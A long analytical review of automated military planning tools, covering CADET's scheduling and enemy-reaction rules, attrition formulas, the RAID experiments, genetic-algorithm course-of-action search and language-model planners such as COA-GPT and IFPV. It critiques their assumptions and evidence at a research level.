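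This result depends on what it means for SEIZE to "start". If SEIZE started when the battalion left the assembly area, it would begin at 2:15 and there would be no conflict. But Ground and colleagues found that officers usually cared more about when a unit first meets the enemy than when it sets off. CADET therefore gives each class of task an "anchor point". For a seizure, this is the first movement inside the area being seized, and the program moves the start of the seizure until after the necessary preliminary tasks, such as the drive. Ground and colleagues expect officers from other armies to have different ideas about anchor points. If so, two allies could enter the same constraint but mean times more than an hour apart.

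A planner could fix the conflict in several ways. The battalion could leave at 2:00 instead of 2:15. SECURE could start at 4:15, or 15 minutes after SEIZE instead of 30. Or the battalion could go through the village and accept 35 more minutes in enemy view. The time windows show that the plan fails by 15 minutes, but the planner has to know why the limits exist to choose among these changes.

### Assigning units and supplies

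When a task is ready for scheduling, the program lists the units that could do it. For a minefield, the division's artillery comes first, followed by artillery under the unit making the main attack. The program takes the first unit on the list, calculates how long the unit will need for the task, and tries start times from earliest to latest. It assigns the task as soon as it finds a period when the unit is free. It tries the next unit only if the first has no free period.

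This is fast, but it can delay a task unnecessarily. Suppose a minefield may start between 2:00 and 4:00, the division's guns are busy until 3:50, and the other guns are free all day. The program waits until 3:50 for the division's guns because they are first on the list.

CADET then subtracts the fuel and ammunition from the unit's stocks and records its estimated losses, using formulas described in a later section. Later batches start from the reduced numbers. As the fighting units move away from their supply base, the program allows more time for each delivery. If the base is too far away, it prompts the planner to move the base forward. If that would take too long, it shows how the shortage restricts the combat unit.

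Kott and colleagues originally planned to use a more elaborate scheduling method. They chose simple rules partly so that the tool would respond like a spreadsheet, in which a user changes one entry and sees the new result almost at once. Users also found the results of the simpler rules easier to understand.

### Why CADET does not undo its choices

When many planners reach a dead end, they backtrack to an earlier choice and try another option. With a few minor exceptions, CADET instead finishes the plan even if it cannot satisfy a limit, and highlights the violations for the user. Ground and colleagues say that it labels a task "questionable" if the task would commit a unit to more than it can do. The published pseudocode does not show how this works. It leaves a task unscheduled when no unit is free, so the actual program must have had a further step.

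Kott and colleagues give several reasons for this decision:

- The program already combines planning, scheduling, routing and loss estimates, and they wanted to keep each part simple.
- Users often know a way around a violation that depends on details the knowledge base lacks, or they decide to accept the risk.
- Users make these decisions best when they can see the whole plan.
- In a war, both sides push their forces to the limit, so a good plan often lies at the edge of what the constraints allow.
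- A violation often means that the commander's concept needs to change, and CADET has no authority to change it.

Time conflicts were by far the most common violations. Others included shortages of supplies and unfavorable ratios of strength in a fight.

The reasons are convincing for limits that a person has set and can relax. If a staff officer guessed that SECURE should start at least 30 minutes after SEIZE, a program would waste effort by rearranging the whole attack to save 15 minutes. The reasons are weaker for physical limits, such as a battery of guns being unable to be in two places at once, because a commander cannot relax them.

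Because CADET does not backtrack, it can miss a feasible plan. Suppose the brigade has two groups of guns. Group A can reach both the ridge and the road that the enemy's tanks will use, and Group B can reach only the ridge. In the fourth batch, CADET schedules a task that requires guns to fire on the ridge from 6:00 to 7:00, and it picks Group A because that group is first on the list. In the ninth batch, it expands another task, which requires guns to fire on the road at 6:30. Only Group A can reach the road, and it is busy. A planner that backtracked would give the ridge to Group B, and both tasks would fit. CADET reports a violation instead. Scheduling the most constrained task first doesn't help here, because the road task did not exist when CADET assigned Group A to the ridge.

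An officer who sees this violation cannot tell from the mark alone whether the commander's concept is impossible or the program made a poor choice five batches earlier. The concept has to change in the first case, but swapping the guns is enough in the second. Kott and colleagues do not report how many violations were of each kind. Because the program does not search for another way to carry out the concept, this omission weakens their argument that violations often point to a faulty concept.

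Backtracking would take time, however. If 20 tasks each have three possible units, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. A good search can rule out most of them without trying each, but nobody can be sure in advance that it will finish in 20 seconds. CADET considers at most 60 task-unit pairings for the same 20 tasks. Its developers accept that the result may not be the best plan and that their approach lacks the provable properties of more formal methods.

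### What a classical planner would have offered

Kott and colleagues considered classical planning as an alternative. A classical planner receives a description of the starting situation, a set of goals and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are true afterward. The planner searches for any set of actions that leads from the start to the goals.

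Graphplan was the leading example of a planning program when CADET was designed. *Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis* (Blum and Furst, 1997) illustrates it with rockets that carry cargo between cities. The program lists everything that might be true after one step, then after two, and so on. At each step, it marks pairs of facts that cannot both be true, such as a rocket being in both London and Paris. Once the goals appear together without such a conflict, it searches backward for actions that achieve them. If it finds none, it adds another step. For the rockets, it finds a three-step plan: load all the cargo, fly, and unload.

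Graphplan undoes bad choices as it searches, so it would have found the swap of guns in the example above. If a valid plan exists, it finds one with the fewest possible steps. Blum and Furst also describe an extension that always stops and reports failure when no valid plan exists. If the description of the actions was accurate, that report would tell an officer that the concept was at fault, not the program.

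But steps have no fixed length, so a two-hour drive and a ten-second radio call each count as one. Graphplan would return a three-step plan that lasts five hours rather than a four-step plan that lasts two. The original version can record that a drive uses up a truck's fuel, but not how many liters, and it cannot require SECURE to start within two hours of SEIZE. Smith and colleagues note that researchers had added time and resources to classical planners, which usually made them much slower. Around 1999, the best planners of Graphplan's type could handle only problems with fewer than about 50 actions, a tenth of the number in a large CADET plan.

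Kott and colleagues also objected that a full description of a realistic battle, with the preconditions and effects of every action, would be very large and hard to build. They wanted a tool that stayed within the commander's concept. A planner given only the goal of holding the crossroads could choose the village road even if the commander wants to use the forest, unless someone adds the forest to the goals.

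### What SIPE-2 and a separate scheduler would have offered

SIPE-2 was closer to what the developers needed. Like CADET, it expands tasks by stored rules, and military planning also motivated its development. Other researchers had already connected it to a scheduler called OPIS. Adopting it would have given CADET tools for writing rules, extensive user interfaces, and ways to monitor a plan during the battle and repair it when events went wrong. CADET had only a minimal interface, and its developers listed continuous replanning during a battle as still to be achieved.

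They rejected SIPE-2 because it was too loosely linked to scheduling and had no built-in way to reason about the enemy. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) likewise describes SIPE-2's own reasoning about time as limited and says full support required an external program, Tachyon.

A loose link between the planner and the scheduler causes trouble when the planner finishes before the scheduler starts. Suppose the planner decides on a helicopter attack that needs three companies at 06:00, and adds refueling, escorts and a rescue team. The scheduler then finds that only two companies are available. The planner has to replan this part of the battle, and its work on the supporting tasks is wasted. If the program interleaved planning and scheduling, it would find the shortage before it planned most of the support.

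A middle way is to have separate programs take turns. Myers, Smith and colleagues (2001), in *Integrating Planning and Scheduling through Intensity Adaptation*, divided a problem into parts and had a task-network planner and a scheduler work on each part in turn. After each part, the planner used the scheduler's results to decide whether to choose options that used more or fewer resources. In tests on air operations, this worked better than the usual "waterfall", in which all the planning comes first. The result supports the view of CADET's developers that early feedback from the schedule is valuable, but it also suggests that they could have had much of that benefit while keeping the planner and the scheduler separate. Kott and colleagues compare CADET with SIPE-2 and Graphplan only by argument and report no test in which the tools planned the same operation.

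### How newer planners change the comparison

Planning software now involves less of a trade-off between expanding tasks by rule and reasoning about time. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* describes SIADEX, a system that narrows time windows during planning, much as CADET does. *FAPE* (2020) presents a planner that handles task hierarchies and time as one system of constraints.

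Planning with quantities such as fuel is still an active research topic. One approach turns the planning problem into a large logical formula and gives it to a general-purpose solver. *Towards Numerical TOHTN Planning with SMT-based HTN-SAT Encoding* (2026) adds numbers to this approach, so that a goal can include a numerical limit, such as a minimum amount of fuel. But it produces a single sequence of actions, while a brigade does dozens of things at once. Current planners of this family also place tasks at numbered steps, which would need clock times before a staff could use them.

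Searching for a plan can also still take too much computing time. *Conditional Timed Partial Orders* (2026), which concerns robots, treats the choice and timing of tasks as one optimization problem and finds that large cases can become intractable. Looser time limits can make the solver slower because they rule out fewer possibilities. To reduce the work, the paper's method finds groups of events that connect to the rest of the plan at only one entry and one exit, and solves each group separately. If the work doubled with every event, solving 40 events together would take about a trillion units of work, while solving four groups of 10 would take about 4,000. A brigade's plan may be harder to divide this way, since all three battalions in the bridge example depend on the same guns.

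*HULK* (2026) plans for large teams of robots in a way closer to CADET's batches. It plans a limited time ahead, then plans the next stretch as time passes. It assigns tasks to subteams within the capacity of the whole fleet, and each subteam divides up the smaller tasks during the operation. CADET plans all its batches before the battle, so a unit that arrives late can make the later ones wrong. A method like HULK's can account for the delay in its next round of planning, but subordinate units then know less in advance about what they will have to do.

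Another way to cope with delays is to remove unnecessary ordering from a finished plan. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* does this while preserving the order that the expansion rules require. In the crossroads example, searching the buildings has to follow the attack on the guards, but refueling a reserve company may come after the attack only because the planner listed it later. Removing that constraint lets the company refuel while the battalion is still on the road.

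## Estimating enemy reactions and losses

A plan can meet every time limit and still fail because of what the enemy does. Kott and Ownby use the term "adversarial reasoning" for computer methods that work out an opponent's situation, intentions and actions while one's own side tries to counter them. The term also covers detecting deception and forming a strategy that allows for the enemy's countermoves.

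An enemy action can get into a machine-made plan in three ways. The user can enter it, for example by stating that a tank company will counterattack at 08:00. A stored rule can generate it, such as one that adds enemy artillery fire whenever enemy guns are in range. Or the software can search for it by comparing the enemy's options and picking the one that serves the enemy best. CADET relies on user entries and stored rules, and does not search.

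User entries can be no more accurate than the officer's picture of the enemy. *EMLCOA 2.0*, an article on how US Marines describe the enemy's most likely course of action, reports from focus groups that Marines writing orders start with a preferred friendly scheme and then describe an enemy who reacts to it. It argues that this gives the enemy "insufficient agency". If an officer enters such a description into CADET, the program will produce a detailed plan against an enemy described to fit the officer's own scheme.

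### Action, reaction and counteraction

CADET's rules for enemy reactions copy the sequence that staffs use in a manual wargame. In the forward passage of lines, the example from the first section, CADET predicts that enemy artillery will fire on the passing brigade and adds friendly tasks to find the guns and fire back. In the pseudocode from Kott and colleagues, one rule runs when the program expands the passage into smaller tasks, and it schedules the enemy's fire to start 15 to 30 minutes before the passage. A second rule runs when the program expands that fire, and it schedules both friendly tasks to start at the same minute as the fire.

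In the published matrix, the enemy's fire starts at H+2:00 and the passage it answers starts at H+2:15, so the reaction comes before the action. "Reaction" here describes the order of the planner's reasoning. On the battlefield, the enemy would presumably be responding to the sight of a brigade marching up to the passage point, which the matrix also places at H+2:00.

The friendly counter-battery fire could not begin in the same minute as the enemy's, because someone has to find the enemy guns first. The entry makes more sense as a reservation. It keeps suitable guns free for that period and subtracts the shells and losses expected from an artillery duel, so the staff can see whether the brigade could sustain one. But those guns are unavailable for other tasks, even if the enemy never fires. The rule also considers only the enemy guns in the program's data. If the staff does not know about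 a battery behind a hill, the plan will not include its fire or a response to it.

The program applies the same method to both sides, so an enemy attack can trigger a friendly reaction. A rule can also list several possible reactions, from which the program chooses one or more based on the state of the battlefield.

Each chain stops at the third step, the counteraction. Kott and colleagues took this limit from military experts and from their own trials, in which longer chains added detail without making the plan more useful. Uncertainty also grows with each step. Suppose each predicted step has a 60% chance of happening if the one before it does. The reaction then has a 60% chance, the counteraction 36% and a fourth step only 22%, so a staff planning for the fourth step would be reserving units for something that probably won't happen.

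### When the enemy would do better not to react

Kott and colleagues argue that this method is good enough. It is fast, and officers can follow it because the reactions come from the doctrine they learned. The experts who wrote the rules also considered likely counteractions, so a rule should seldom propose a reaction that would be disastrous for the enemy. Officers who reviewed CADET's plans never complained that it neglected the enemy, and the plans seemed to anticipate enemy moves far ahead. But Kott and Ownby call this foresight "largely an illusion", because the program works backward from key events that a human already put in the concept.

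The developers also concede that a rule may predict an enemy reaction that is very vulnerable to a counteraction. An intelligent enemy would avoid that reaction, and a large part of the plan would then be wrong.

In Ground and colleagues' main example, the published passage rule checks only whether the enemy has guns in range, not whether firing them would be wise. Yet they write that artillery tends to fire less when the other side can credibly fire back, and that US forces have sometimes fired to draw enemy guns into replying so that they could destroy them.

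Here is an invented version of the choice. The friendly guns can stay near the passage point or move forward early with the brigade. The enemy's guns can fire during the passage or wait until the brigade is 10 km farther on. The table gives the number of vehicles the brigade loses:

| | Enemy fires during the passage | Enemy waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly guns stay** | 2 | 10 |
| **Friendly guns move early** | 10 | 2 |

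The rule predicts fire during the passage, so the guns stay and the plan shows a loss of 2 vehicles. An enemy who expects this will wait, and the brigade will lose 10 vehicles. A program that searched one step further would detect the problem. But if it simply moved the guns early, an enemy who expected that would fire during the passage, and the brigade would again lose 10.

Neither choice is safe if the enemy can predict it. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions that depend on an opponent's decisions, and its solution here is to choose at random. If the guns stay with a probability of one half, the brigade loses 6 vehicles on average whatever the enemy does. A commander may not want to toss a coin, but could get some of the same benefit by hiding the guns' movements. Rules that follow published doctrine make the choice easier to predict, because the enemy can read the doctrine too.

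An officer who spots the problem can enter the delayed fire as an expected enemy action and rerun CADET in 20 seconds. The method works well as a checklist of routine dangers that a tired staff might forget, but it is much weaker as a forecast of what a clever opponent will do. The finished matrix presents the checklist items and the forecasts in the same way.

### Planners that search for the enemy's reply

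Kott and colleagues considered a program, Adversarial Planner, which also follows the action-reaction-counteraction sequence but finds the enemy's moves by search. Each action has preconditions, and the program looks for enemy actions that would make one of them false. For example, a division can cross a river only if the bridge is standing. The program can find this threat if its list of enemy actions includes blowing up bridges, even though nobody wrote a rule about river crossings.

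That would have filled one of CADET's gaps, but the developers declined it for three reasons. Like the classical planners they rejected, it needed a laborious description of every action. The program could reason about time, but assigning scarce units and supplies was not integral to it. They also doubted that officers would be comfortable with countermoves that the program had found in a way they could not follow. This last objection seems weaker, because an officer can understand and judge "The enemy may blow up the bridge, and the crossing needs the bridge" without following the whole search. As with SIPE-2, the developers also gave up the ability to monitor and repair a plan during the battle.

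CADET's developers also decided against game-theoretic methods, which choose a strategy for each side by considering how the other would respond. With these methods, as with classical planning, the program might depart from the commander's concept. The methods available at the time also worked best for moving pieces and firing weapons, whereas many of CADET's tasks involve coordination, such as arranging for two brigades to share a road. Without game-theoretic methods, CADET had to leave the strategy to the user.

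### How CADET estimates losses

Whether a reaction is worth the enemy's while depends on what it costs each side. CADET estimates the losses in every fight. If A is the attacker's strength and D the defender's, and all other factors are equal, the published formulas reduce to:

- attacker's loss rate = K × (D/A)^0.41
- defender's loss rate = K × (D/A)^−0.41

The loss rate is the fraction of a force's personnel lost in the fight, and K is the rate when the two sides are equally strong. The program multiplies the result by another constant to get weapon losses. The table below uses an invented K of 4% and treats strength as the number of soldiers.

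| Attackers | Defenders | Attacker's rate | Defender's rate | Attackers lost | Defenders lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | K | K | 40 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.75K | 1.33K | 60 | 53 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.64K | 1.57K | 76 | 63 |

Sending more attackers lowers the risk to each one but raises the total number lost, from 40 to 76. A commander who looks only at percentages would see the larger attack as having lighter losses.

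The exponent of 0.41 makes the estimate fairly insensitive to errors about the enemy's strength. If the 2,000 attackers meet 1,500 defenders instead of 1,000, their loss rate rises by about 18%, from 60 soldiers to 71. The rate would double only if the defender were about 5.4 times as strong as expected.

Other formulas give much larger changes. The Lanchester equations relate a unit's losses to the size of its opponent, and *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977) describes them as widely used. In their simplest form for aimed fire, losses are proportional to the number of opponents, so 50% more defenders would cause 50% more casualties among the attackers, or 90 instead of 60. The choice of formula therefore determines how much a mistake by the intelligence staff appears to matter.

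The full version of CADET's formula also multiplies the defender's strength by factors for terrain and posture, such as whether the troops have dug in. Factors whose product is 2 cancel an attacker's two-to-one advantage in numbers. The formula also multiplies the defender's losses directly by the posture factor. As published, a posture that makes defenders 1.5 times as effective therefore raises their losses by 27%. One would expect dug-in troops to lose fewer people, so this may be a misprint, or the two posture factors may have different values despite sharing a name.

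### How well such formulas predict real battles

CADET's coefficients come partly from Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel and military historian who derived formulas from records of past battles. Ground and colleagues found that Dupuy's approach gave results users did not expect, so they convened panels of active and retired officers and changed the equations and coefficients to match the officers' judgment.

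CADET's estimates imitate expert opinion. This has some justification, since serving officers may know things about current weapons that are missing from older battle records. But agreement between the program and officers is therefore not independent evidence that either is right. If officers generally underestimate losses in attacks on towns, the program will too.

Dupuy's original models have been tested more than most. Lawrence (2017), in *Validating Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models*, counts six or seven validation tests of them and knows of no US Defense Department combat model that has had more than one. Lawrence writes for the Dupuy Institute, which owns the model, so the count is not neutral. The tests also do not validate CADET's formula, because CADET's developers had changed it from Dupuy's original.

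Even the tested model can be badly wrong about a single battle. Lawrence (1997), in *Validating A Combat Model (Part VIII)*, describes the battle of Tu-Vu, in which about 7,000 Viet Minh attacked 420 Moroccan defenders:

| | Model's prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers lost | 208 | 1,200 |
| Defenders lost | 140 | 250 |
| Winner | Defender | Attacker |

The attackers lost nearly six times as many people as predicted. Lawrence chose this battle as an example of failure, so it shows how large an error can be but not how often such errors occur. Still, an error this large would matter more to a planner than good average accuracy, because a battalion that expects to lose 3% of its soldiers and loses 17% may be unable to carry out its next task.

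The Dupuy Institute also states, on an undated page, that the US Army has neither an approved tool nor a formal method for estimating casualties. By the institute's account, the Army's version of the three-to-one rule for force ratios implies that the defender wins half the time at those odds. The institute finds no support for this in almost 400 years of battles. In its American Civil War data, attackers already won half the time at odds between about 2.1 to one and 2.3 to one.

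A newer way to get coefficients is to fit them to a detailed simulation. *Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation* (2026) does this for a meeting engagement, in which two forces run into each other. Detections, hits and kills are random in the simulation, and 500 repetitions even out the chance results. The paper compares ways of fitting Lanchester equations to the output and recommends least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the equations and the simulation. A planning tool could use the fitted equations to approximate a slow simulation quickly. But any mistake in the simulation, such as tanks that spot each other too easily, carries over into the coefficients.

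### RAID and the attempt to predict a live enemy

CADET's shortcomings influenced a later DARPA program, Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), which ran from 2004 to 2008. *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* (Kott and Ownby, 2005) lists the gaps RAID was meant to fill. Existing tools did not anticipate how an enemy might counter a plan, and they did not reason about deception. They also ignored soldiers' emotions and how confusion spreads through a chain of command.

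RAID addressed a smaller problem than CADET. While a company was fighting a guerrilla-like force in a city, RAID predicted what that force would do over about the next half hour. One part of the software estimated the emotions and goals of enemy teams, and another looked for deception. A third predicted movements using Linguistic Geometry, a game-based method that CADET's developers had considered but decided not to use. RAID's developers estimated the size of the problem in the first tests at 10^10,700, far too large to search completely, so the method used a few general rules to pick promising moves.

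*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005. A commander led 18 four-person teams and five armored vehicles against 20 enemy teams of three in a simulated battle of about two hours. The same commander fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experienced people, which a unit of this size would not normally have. The order varied. Five experienced wargamers played the enemy, and they could not tell which version they were facing.

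The commander scored higher with RAID than with the staff in 11 of 18 pairs. If the two were equally good, RAID would win at least 11 pairs by chance about 24% of the time. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, with a standard deviation of 10. Ownby and Kott reported a statistical significance of 81%, below the usual standard of 95%. The tests therefore suggest that RAID was about as useful as four experienced people, but do not establish that it was better.

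The evidence is stronger for narrower tasks. RAID's predictions of where enemy teams would go were off by about half as much as the staff's. RAID also identified demoralized or unenthusiastic enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. It caught four of the nine feints the enemy players attempted, and the staff caught three. Ownby and Kott do not say how often either raised a false alarm about a feint, although the program's 2005 plan included false positives among its measures. RAID's four out of nine is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms, because a program that called every movement a feint would have caught all nine.

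Two features of the tests limit how far the scores apply to a real battle. Both sides knew exactly where everyone was, so there were no ambushes to discover. The commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations. The scores therefore measure how good the advice was when people followed it, not whether a commander would recognize and reject bad advice.

In later experiments, reported in Kott and Milks (2016), *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, each side started with information on only about 20 to 25% of the opposing force instead of complete information. The researchers measured how accurately RAID and the staff estimated the enemy's current positions. The error was the radius at which circles drawn around the estimated positions contained half of the actual enemy positions.

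| | RAID | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates with an error of 50 m or less | 33.9% | 9.6% |
| Error that 60% of estimates did not exceed | 76 m | 115 m |

This is a clear advantage for RAID, but in estimating where the enemy is now, not where it will move next. Kott and Milks acknowledge that the measure ignores the less accurate half of the positions in each estimate, and that counting 60% of them instead of 50% could change the conclusion. RAID also recorded an estimate every minute, while the staff produced a new one about every 15 minutes. If the scoring used old staff estimates, some of the gap may reflect the time the staff took to draw them rather than poor judgment. In a city, an error of 76 m can put an enemy team in the wrong building or on the wrong street.

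Kott and Milks defend the comparison with a human staff by arguing that the raw error depends heavily on how well the enemy hides. Any system would look bad against a skilled opponent, so it is fairer to give people and software the same information and see which does better. This is a good way to compare the two, but a commander about to send soldiers down a street also needs to know how large the error is likely to be.

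The Army then tried RAID with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. A company commander used it in a moving vehicle, and a battalion staff used it at headquarters. It suggested likely ambushes, hidden positions and routes of retreat. Kott and Milks say the Army was adopting the tool and cite 2007 plans to put its technology into an experimental version of an intelligence system, but they give no results from the live trials.

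After working on software to predict an enemy's next half hour, DARPA started the SCEPTER program to develop whole machine-generated strategies that can help human planners. Charles River Analytics, a contractor on the program, announced a $9.9 million award for the second phase, following $4 million for the first. The company's system combines learning with symbolic reasoning and uses strategic games to forecast how opposing forces would fare. It is meant to rival human experts at planning complex operations, including choosing the strategy, which CADET left to the commander.

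## Generating the concept itself, from search to language models

CADET does elaboration, working out the details of a concept that a person has written. A program that generates a concept has to choose the main tasks itself. For the brigade at the bridge, it would decide whether to go through the forest, take the ridge first or cross the river somewhere else.

Generating a concept is harder to specify than elaborating one. A program that elaborates starts from the commander's concept, and the staff can enter most of the rest as time limits, routes and stocks. A program that generates concepts also needs a definition of which concepts it may propose and a way to rank them. If the definition includes only attacks on the bridge, the program will never propose crossing by boat 5 km upstream. If the ranking counts only casualties, the program will rank staying in camp first, even though that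 would not accomplish the mission.

A generated concept is also harder to judge than an elaborated plan. An officer can check an elaborated plan against the commander's concept, for example by seeing whether 2nd Battalion still goes through the forest, but there is nothing comparable to check a new concept against. The forest attack and the ridge attack may both be feasible, and the better choice depends on how the enemy reacts, how many casualties the commander will accept and what the division needs the next day. After the battle, nobody finds out how the rejected concept would have gone. Developers therefore usually score concepts in a simulation, so any mistake in the simulation can change which concept scores highest.

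### Early search with FOX-GA

FOX-GA, a program from 1998, generated concepts with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of candidate plans and scores each one. It makes new candidates by combining parts of good ones and changing a few parts at random, then discards the worst and repeats.

FOX-GA's developers faced two problems that later tools share. The first was that a detailed combat simulation could take hours to assess one plan, and the algorithm had to assess thousands, so they wrote a much coarser and faster wargame. The second was that genetic algorithms tend to produce near-copies of one good plan, so they added a rule that kept different kinds of plan in the collection so that the commander had a real choice.

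### Placing a battalion by search

In *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025) at the Swedish Defence Research Agency use a genetic algorithm for a narrower problem. Their method recommends where to put the platoons of a mechanized battalion to stop an enemy advance. It is meant mainly for use during a battle, when the situation keeps changing.

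In their test, 16 enemy platoons advance across Rådmansö, near the Swedish town of Norrtälje. The researchers marked 14 areas, called "boxes", along the enemy's routes. A candidate plan assigns each friendly platoon to a box. The 16 friendly platoons can be assigned in 14¹⁶ ways, or about 2.2 billion billion, if every platoon counts as different. The mission, the enemy's routes and the friendly speed of 30 km an hour are fixed.

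The search works as follows:

1. Simulate and score 256 starting assignments, spread across the range of possibilities.
2. Make a new assignment. In 40% of cases, take a good one and move a single platoon, usually to a nearby box. In the other 60%, use the genetic algorithm, which normally combines two good assignments by taking each platoon's box from one or the other at random.
3. Simulate the battle and score the new assignment.
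4. Add it to the collection and drop the worst.
5. Stop when 17 rounds in a row, each with 12 new assignments, have produced nothing that ranks among the best 40.

For ten friendly platoons, the search examines about 4,500 assignments and takes an average of 456 seconds on 12 processor cores.

The score depends on "combat value", a measure on which a fully capable armored battalion counts as 1.0. If R is the enemy's combat value at the end and B is the friendly side's, the score is:

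1.1 × R − 0.2 × B

A lower score is better. Under the formula, removing one point of enemy combat value justifies losing as much as 5.5 points of friendly value. A commander who needs the battalion again the next morning might want a different ratio.

Schubert and colleagues treat a score below zero as a friendly victory, but the formula can give a negative score even when the enemy has broken through. For example, if one enemy infantry platoon gets through undamaged (R = 0.041) and four friendly infantry platoons are also undamaged (B = 0.25), the score is about −0.005.

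The combat values and loss percentages come from tables used at the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth. The duration of each fight depends on rates of advance from Trevor Dupuy's work, which also supplied some of CADET's coefficients. The loss tables have some odd entries. These are the ones for a prepared defense against a prepared attack:

| Defender's strength relative to the attacker | Defender loses | Attacker loses |
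|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 15% | 40% |
| 2 to 1 | 10% | 65% |
| 3 to 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 4 to 1 | 10% | 60% |

In the program's combat calculation, an attacker outnumbered three to one loses less than half as much per round as one outnumbered two to one, which makes little sense. After one round, a fresh attacker outnumbered three to one has 70% of its combat value left. One outnumbered two to one has 35%, close to the 30% at which the program stops the fight. An officer who looks up one battle may never encounter this anomaly, but a search that tries thousands of assignments can favor plans that exploit it, for example by keeping a platoon out of a fight where it would help.

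In the simulation, the friendly side needed at least seven platoons to stop the enemy's 16. The best plan put five infantry platoons in one box for the main fight and one farther forward to delay the enemy. Seven platoons left little margin for error. The program sorted the assignments into 51 groups of similar plans, and only two groups contained a winning plan. Schubert and colleagues show the commander the best plan from each group, because a commander given a single recommendation could only accept or reject it.

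The enemy platoons in this test follow routes recorded in a 2003 demonstration, whatever happens in the other boxes, and the simulation ignores terrain and weather. Whenever friendly platoons win a fight, the program tries up to 40 onward moves per surviving platoon and keeps the one that turns out best. The conclusion that seven platoons are enough therefore depends on an enemy who never changes course and a friendly commander who always picks the best next move the program has found.

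### How a language model plans

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. When asked for a plan, it writes one piece at a time, predicting each from the request and what it has already written. Its training text includes many descriptions of battles and river crossings, so it can suggest boats even though no programmer listed them as an option. It can also produce a plan without a scoring formula.

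A language model doesn't automatically subtract fuel from a truck or mark a battalion as busy. It has to write out the calculation or call another program to do it. Newer systems often do both, and revise the plan when they get the result. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2023 and 2024 that found language models weak at tracking what an action requires and what it changes. That research tested older models, but developers add separate checks because of the same problem.

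Developers can adapt a model without retraining it by putting doctrine, rules and examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. This is much quicker than writing a CADET-style procedure for every class of task. But the model may not follow everything in the prompt, whereas a stored procedure runs the same way every time.

### COA-GPT

Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory built *COA-GPT*, an early planner of this kind. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, and a related version that accepted images. The user supplied the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position. The prompt also contained short extracts from doctrine, such as the names of six forms of maneuver and four kinds of offensive task.

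The model returned several concepts, each with a name, a short explanation and one command for every friendly unit. A unit could either move to a point and fight whatever it met, or attack a particular enemy unit. The prompt asked the model to explain why each concept was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, the standards that Army staffs use. But asking a model to explain why a plan is feasible encourages it to argue for the plan, and the prompt included no calculation that could show the plan was infeasible.

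The test used a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The game awarded 10 points for each unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed, and deducted 10 for each friendly unit that was lost or retreated across a bridge. The published scoring lists no points for holding the objective. A unit that crossed, destroyed one enemy and was then lost earned a net 10 points, so the scoring rewarded attacks even when they brought heavy losses.

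Goecks and Waytowich generated five concepts with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each concept ten times. Without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier programs trained by reinforcement learning, which improve by trial and error. The best of those programs had needed to train on 112,000 simulated battles, while COA-GPT produced a concept in seconds.

The tool's best version scored 3.4% less than a human expert who played the game in real time. Every concept that received feedback got the same two comments, to keep the comparison consistent. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to assign the scout to a particular bridge and split the remaining ground units into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. These comments gave nearly every unit its main task, so the score after feedback is better evidence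 that the model could elaborate a human's idea than that it could generate a good one.

The human expert also lost the fewest units and destroyed the most, while COA-GPT's plans lost more units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest COA-GPT's losses were higher because it gave each unit one command at the start, whereas the other players could give new commands throughout. The enemy held fixed positions apart from one aviation unit on a set patrol, so the test could not show how a concept would fare against an opponent who adjusted to it.

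The Army has kept developing the tool. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes it as an experimental platform used at a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, from July 17 to 29, 2026. Leaders can now express their intent by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap in new AI components without rebuilding the system. The Army wants to cut planning from hours or days to seconds, which would leave no time for anyone to read the plan. The announcement doesn't include results from the exercise.

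### IFPV's four agents

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Zhengzhou University in China, divide the work among several agents, programs that each have their own role. Their system, IFPV, plans air strikes. Bombers have to destroy a command center protected by layers of air defense, while fighters escort them and attack the defenses. The agents work in this order:

1. **Pathfinder** proposes several rough routes that fit the commander's intent and avoid known threats.
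2. **Analyst** runs a quick simulation of each route and estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time needed.
3. **Planner** turns the routes and estimates into timed actions for every aircraft, such as when to turn and when to fire.
4. **Validator** applies fixed rules on resources, timing and the logic of the actions. If the plan breaks a rule, it returns the violation to Planner, which repairs the plan and submits it again.

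If Planner schedules a fighter to fire four missiles when it carries only two, Validator reports the shortage, and Planner could then give two of the shots to another fighter. CADET would have finished the plan and highlighted the problem for an officer.

A two-dimensional simulation then tests the finished plan. A weapon's chance of hitting falls with distance, by the formula:

p = p₀ × (a + b × (1 − d/R)), where a + b = 1

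Here p₀ is the chance at zero distance, d is the distance and R is the maximum range. With invented values of p₀ = 60%, a = b = 0.5 and R = 40 km, the chance is 45% at 20 km, 30% at 40 km and zero beyond that. Fighters can also suppress an air-defense unit temporarily, making it fire more slowly and less accurately, so the bombers may get through.

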